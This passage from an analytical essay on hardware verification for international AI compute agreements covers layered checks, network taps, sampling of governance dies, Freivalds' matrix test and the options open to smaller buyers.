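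A competent neutral body may also be hard to find. It would need expensive microscopes and people who understand the newest processes, most of whom work for the companies or states involved. Baker and colleagues add that a third party takes longer to set up than direct inspection by a rival, and lacks a major state's intelligence services. They mention a compromise in which a national verification office employs citizens of third countries.

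Baker and colleagues themselves rely less on any one inspector. They propose six layers of verification for large-scale AI computing:

- security features built into the chips
- taps that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could detect violations by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. If each layer missed half of all violations and the misses were independent, only one violation in 64 would get past them all. The independence assumption is weak because the first three layers all depend on electronics that somebody has to make and check, and the other three depend on people in the same country being able to talk or unable to keep a secret. If the layers within each group all missed the same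 violations, one violation in four would get through.

The first layer, the security features in AI chips, is the least ready. Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, these features will have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues prefer to begin with separate devices, which both sides could design together, keep simple and check by taking apart a random sample. They still expect cheaters to be able to bypass both the chip features and the separate devices until much more research is done.

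Cankaya goes further and tries to avoid any chip that both sides have to trust. The system would work as follows:

1. Optical splitters copy the traffic on the cables into and out of a group of AI servers.
2. A device called a network tap computes hashes of this traffic. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to bring the matching data into a sealed environment.
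4. Each side's own computer there repeats the AI computation and checks it against the rules.
5. A result leaves only if both computers agree, over a link that both sides can read.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes how to hash a cluster's traffic. Both sides have to inspect only enclosures and simple optical components, so nobody needs to inspect silicon in depth. One such component, a basic splitter, is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Cankaya wants the system to work with existing accelerators, be ready within weeks or months, and cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent.

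MIRI's researchers have changed their emphasis on this point. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" but listed it among the things to start developing early. They also argued that physical access can often replace technical methods that are not ready, and Cankaya's design uses this idea. Cankaya justifies giving up on trusted silicon partly by saying that altered doping is nearly impossible to detect, even with electron microscopy. This overstates the difficulty, although checking a whole accelerator for altered doping would take far too long.

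Cankaya's system depends on guards, cameras and sensors for as long as the agreement lasts. Cankaya calls the analysis of possible attacks under-developed, and asks readers whether it is realistic to require that incoming traffic account for everything that leaves the servers. A mismatch could be due to cheating or a malfunction, and the two sides would need a procedure for telling which. The system monitors a data centre's computations and doesn't inspect the circuits in its chips. It could make reporting an accelerator's location over the network harder, but it wouldn't reveal a circuit that stops the chip on a certain date.

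Cross-checking could also help with chip inspection, although Cankaya doesn't propose this. The two sides could each put a computer in the closed room, give both computers the same images and secret layout, and release a list of differences only if both computers produced the same list. Neither side would have to trust the other's computer, though both would have to be satisfied that the images were genuine.

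### An order of 100,000 accelerators

Suppose a state imports 100,000 accelerators from a rival at $40,000 each, or $4 billion in total. The two governments have agreed on limits to AI training, and a separate governance die beside each accelerator enforces them. The die measures 10 mm² and is made on a 28 nm process, as was the most advanced chip in the Bochum experiment. The maker publishes the die's full design with the foundry's consent. Both states inspect the die, because the importer fears a hidden shut-off and the exporter fears that the importer has bribed someone to weaken the limits.

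Sampling is cheap because the die is so small. A standard 300 mm wafer holds about 6,500 dies, so a lot of 25 wafers provides about 160,000. The two sides can therefore choose their samples before anyone attaches a die to an expensive accelerator.

Small dies give an insider another option. The mask for a large accelerator usually carries one copy of the die, while a mask for a 10 mm² die has room for about 80. The insider could alter only one of those copies, which would put the change into about one die in 80 on every wafer. A random sample of 80 dies would miss the change 37 per cent of the time, but a sample of one die from each of the 80 mask positions would be certain to include it.

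| Stage | Importing state | Exporting state and maker | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Reviews the source code and checks the layout against it | Publish the code, layout and cell drawings, and avoid cells that look alike | One design |
| Manufacture | Posts inspectors at the mask store and on the production line | Post their own inspectors beside them | 25 wafers, about 160,000 dies |
| Sampling | Draws 80 dies and images them in its own laboratory | Draw and image another 80 | Ten microscopes per side, about four months |
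| Assembly | Watches the packaging and X-rays some packages for extra wires | Watch the packaging | 100,000 packages |
| Delivery | Scans every governance die in infrared | May attend | 20 machines, about ten weeks |

The four-month estimate assumes the pace of the Bochum experiment and covers only the transistor layer. Imaging ten layers of wiring in the most important square millimetre of each die would add about another four months. If a microscope costs $3 million, ten would cost each side less than 1 per cent of the price of the accelerators. The infrared estimate assumes that machines run day and night and take 20 minutes per die, the slower of Huang's two speeds. If the die is to go into a sealed enclosure, the importer has to scan it first.

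If one laboratory reports an altered die, the other can open a die from the same mask position. A change to the mask should appear in both dies, so neither side could easily invent a change.

Aarne and Petrie describe further safeguards for manufacturing. The foundry's machines could be locked to the agreed design, so that printing any other would need an international representative's approval. Someone other than the manufacturer would test the chips, which would be randomly assigned to laboratories. Aarne and Petrie also suggest assigning the finished devices to customers at random.

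They suggest testing about one finished device in a thousand and imaging some of those. If 1,000 devices in a delivery were altered, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. For this order, the sample would be 100 devices, worth $4 million. Sampling bare dies is much cheaper but can't detect changes made during or after packaging, so the two sides should probably test a few finished devices as well.

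Allowing inspections of a chip factory would be a large political concession. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that these inspections could reveal whether a plant was leaving out agreed governance mechanisms. But Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, found that only three of the eight proposals they compared included chip factory inspections, while seven included on-site inspectors where the chips are used. They also point out that only a handful of plants can make advanced AI chips, so an agreement would need few inspectors.

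The arrangement would take years to prepare. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop governance hardware inside AI chips, and another four years for it to become widespread. But Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of a separate security processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Ansari warns that a single governance processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much it would slow the accelerator down. Ansari recommends aiming for a good chance of detecting tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than a device that nobody can tamper with.

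The two states could instead each supply a governance die. In a scheme that Aarne and Petrie outline, everything passes through both dies, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Neither state could then use a backdoor in its own die to evade the rules, and third countries could trust the pair as long as they believed the two states were not working together. Aarne and Petrie give example figures of 5 per cent extra cost with one processor and 10 per cent with two. But either state could shut down the accelerators by making its own die give the wrong output, as China feared with the H20. The two states would still need to put the circuit that compares the outputs inside an enclosure they both trusted, or inside several nested enclosures.

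### The unpublished accelerator

Even if every governance die is perfect, the accelerator beside it has at least 80 billion transistors whose layout the importer has never seen. The accelerator could contain a timer that stops it on a certain date, or a circuit that corrupts results when a rare value appears in the data. The governance die can block suspicious traffic, but that would not prevent either kind of sabotage, because neither needs such traffic to work.

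The exporter has a similar but smaller problem if the governance die relies on counters inside the accelerator. But it can question its own company and read the layout, so most of the remaining risk falls on the importer.

The importer could reduce its risk somewhat by comparing infrared images of its accelerators with images of units sold in the exporter's own market, or by asking the maker to commit to the accelerator's layout and then reveal randomly chosen tiles of it. Neither check would reliably find a small circuit that the maker had put into every unit.

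### Verifiable ASICs

The importer could also have a trusted chip check the accelerator's answers, using a proof that the accelerator supplies with each result. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) notes that the trusted chip may be orders of magnitude slower or more expensive than an advanced untrusted one. (An ASIC is a chip designed for one purpose.) The scheme is therefore useful only if checking a result takes much less computation than producing it.

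Matrix multiplication, the main task of an AI accelerator, shows how checking can be so much easier. A test that the mathematician Rusins Freivalds devised in the 1970s is simpler than the proofs in verifiable ASICs, and needs nothing from the fast chip except its answer. Suppose the accelerator claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. The ordinary method takes 10,000³ multiplications, or a trillion. The trusted chip instead picks a random list r of 10,000 zeros and ones, and checks whether:

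A × (B × r) = C × r

Each of the three products multiplies one matrix by one list, so the test takes about 300 million multiplications. If C is wrong, a single test misses the error at most half the time. The chance that 20 tests with fresh lists all miss it is below one in a million. Those 20 tests take six billion multiplications, about 1/167 of the number needed to repeat the work.

Reading the data is a bigger obstacle than the arithmetic. The three matrices take up about 600 megabytes at two bytes per number, and an H100 can multiply two matrices of this size in roughly two milliseconds. To check every result, the trusted chip would have to read about 300 gigabytes a second. At the 10 gigabits a second that Huang expects of an external security device, a governance die could check about one result in 240. These results would be chosen at random after the accelerator had committed to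 its answers.

Spot checks at that rate would soon expose an accelerator that was often wrong, but would probably miss one that corrupted a single important result. AI chips also round their numbers, so the two sides of the equation match only approximately, and a small deliberate error could be mistaken for rounding. Cankaya proposes that each side rerun random samples of the work on its own computers for now, and switch to cryptographic proofs if they become practical.

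Verifiable ASICs therefore cover only part of the gap, and even a correct answer doesn't rule out that the chip contains a timer, leaks information or does other work. Proofs could help show the exporter that no large training run was hidden among the declared work, if that work kept the accelerators busy all the time. Checking this requires knowing how fast the accelerators really are. Baker and colleagues point out that an untrusted designer could give false performance figures, and propose checking them by comparing the chips with known devices or taking the chips apart.

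### A company with less leverage

A company that buys 1,000 accelerators for $40 million can't demand much of this. The maker has bigger customers, and the foundry has no reason to let the company's inspectors in. If the maker offers a published governance die, the company can use one of Huang's automatic machines to scan all of its units in infrared in about two weeks. It can also have a laboratory open the governance dies from failed accelerators.

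Beyond that, the company has to rely on inspections by others. If two states had inspected a lot and published their results, a buyer whose governance dies came from the same lot would get most of the benefit for free. The buyer would need records linking its serial numbers to that lot and mask set, and could ask for those records in the purchase contract. Aarne and Petrie also want security researchers to be able to get randomly selected devices and try to attack them, which would help buyers who have no laboratory.

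The neutral bodies that Ilhan and colleagues propose would probably be more useful to such a company than to a state. The company can't afford its own electron-microscope programme, and it may accept a certificate that a rival government would reject. It should still find out who pays the certifier, because a certifier that depends on the maker's fees has a reason to inspect less thoroughly.

The largest cloud companies are in a much better position. Google and Microsoft helped develop Caliptra, so they had a say in the design of a governance circuit before anyone built it into a chip. They also buy enough accelerators to ask for samples, production records and perhaps a supervised look at the layout. Nvidia or AMD might agree to this more readily for a customer than for a foreign state, but both chipmakers would have to be careful, because Google and Microsoft design their own AI accelerators.
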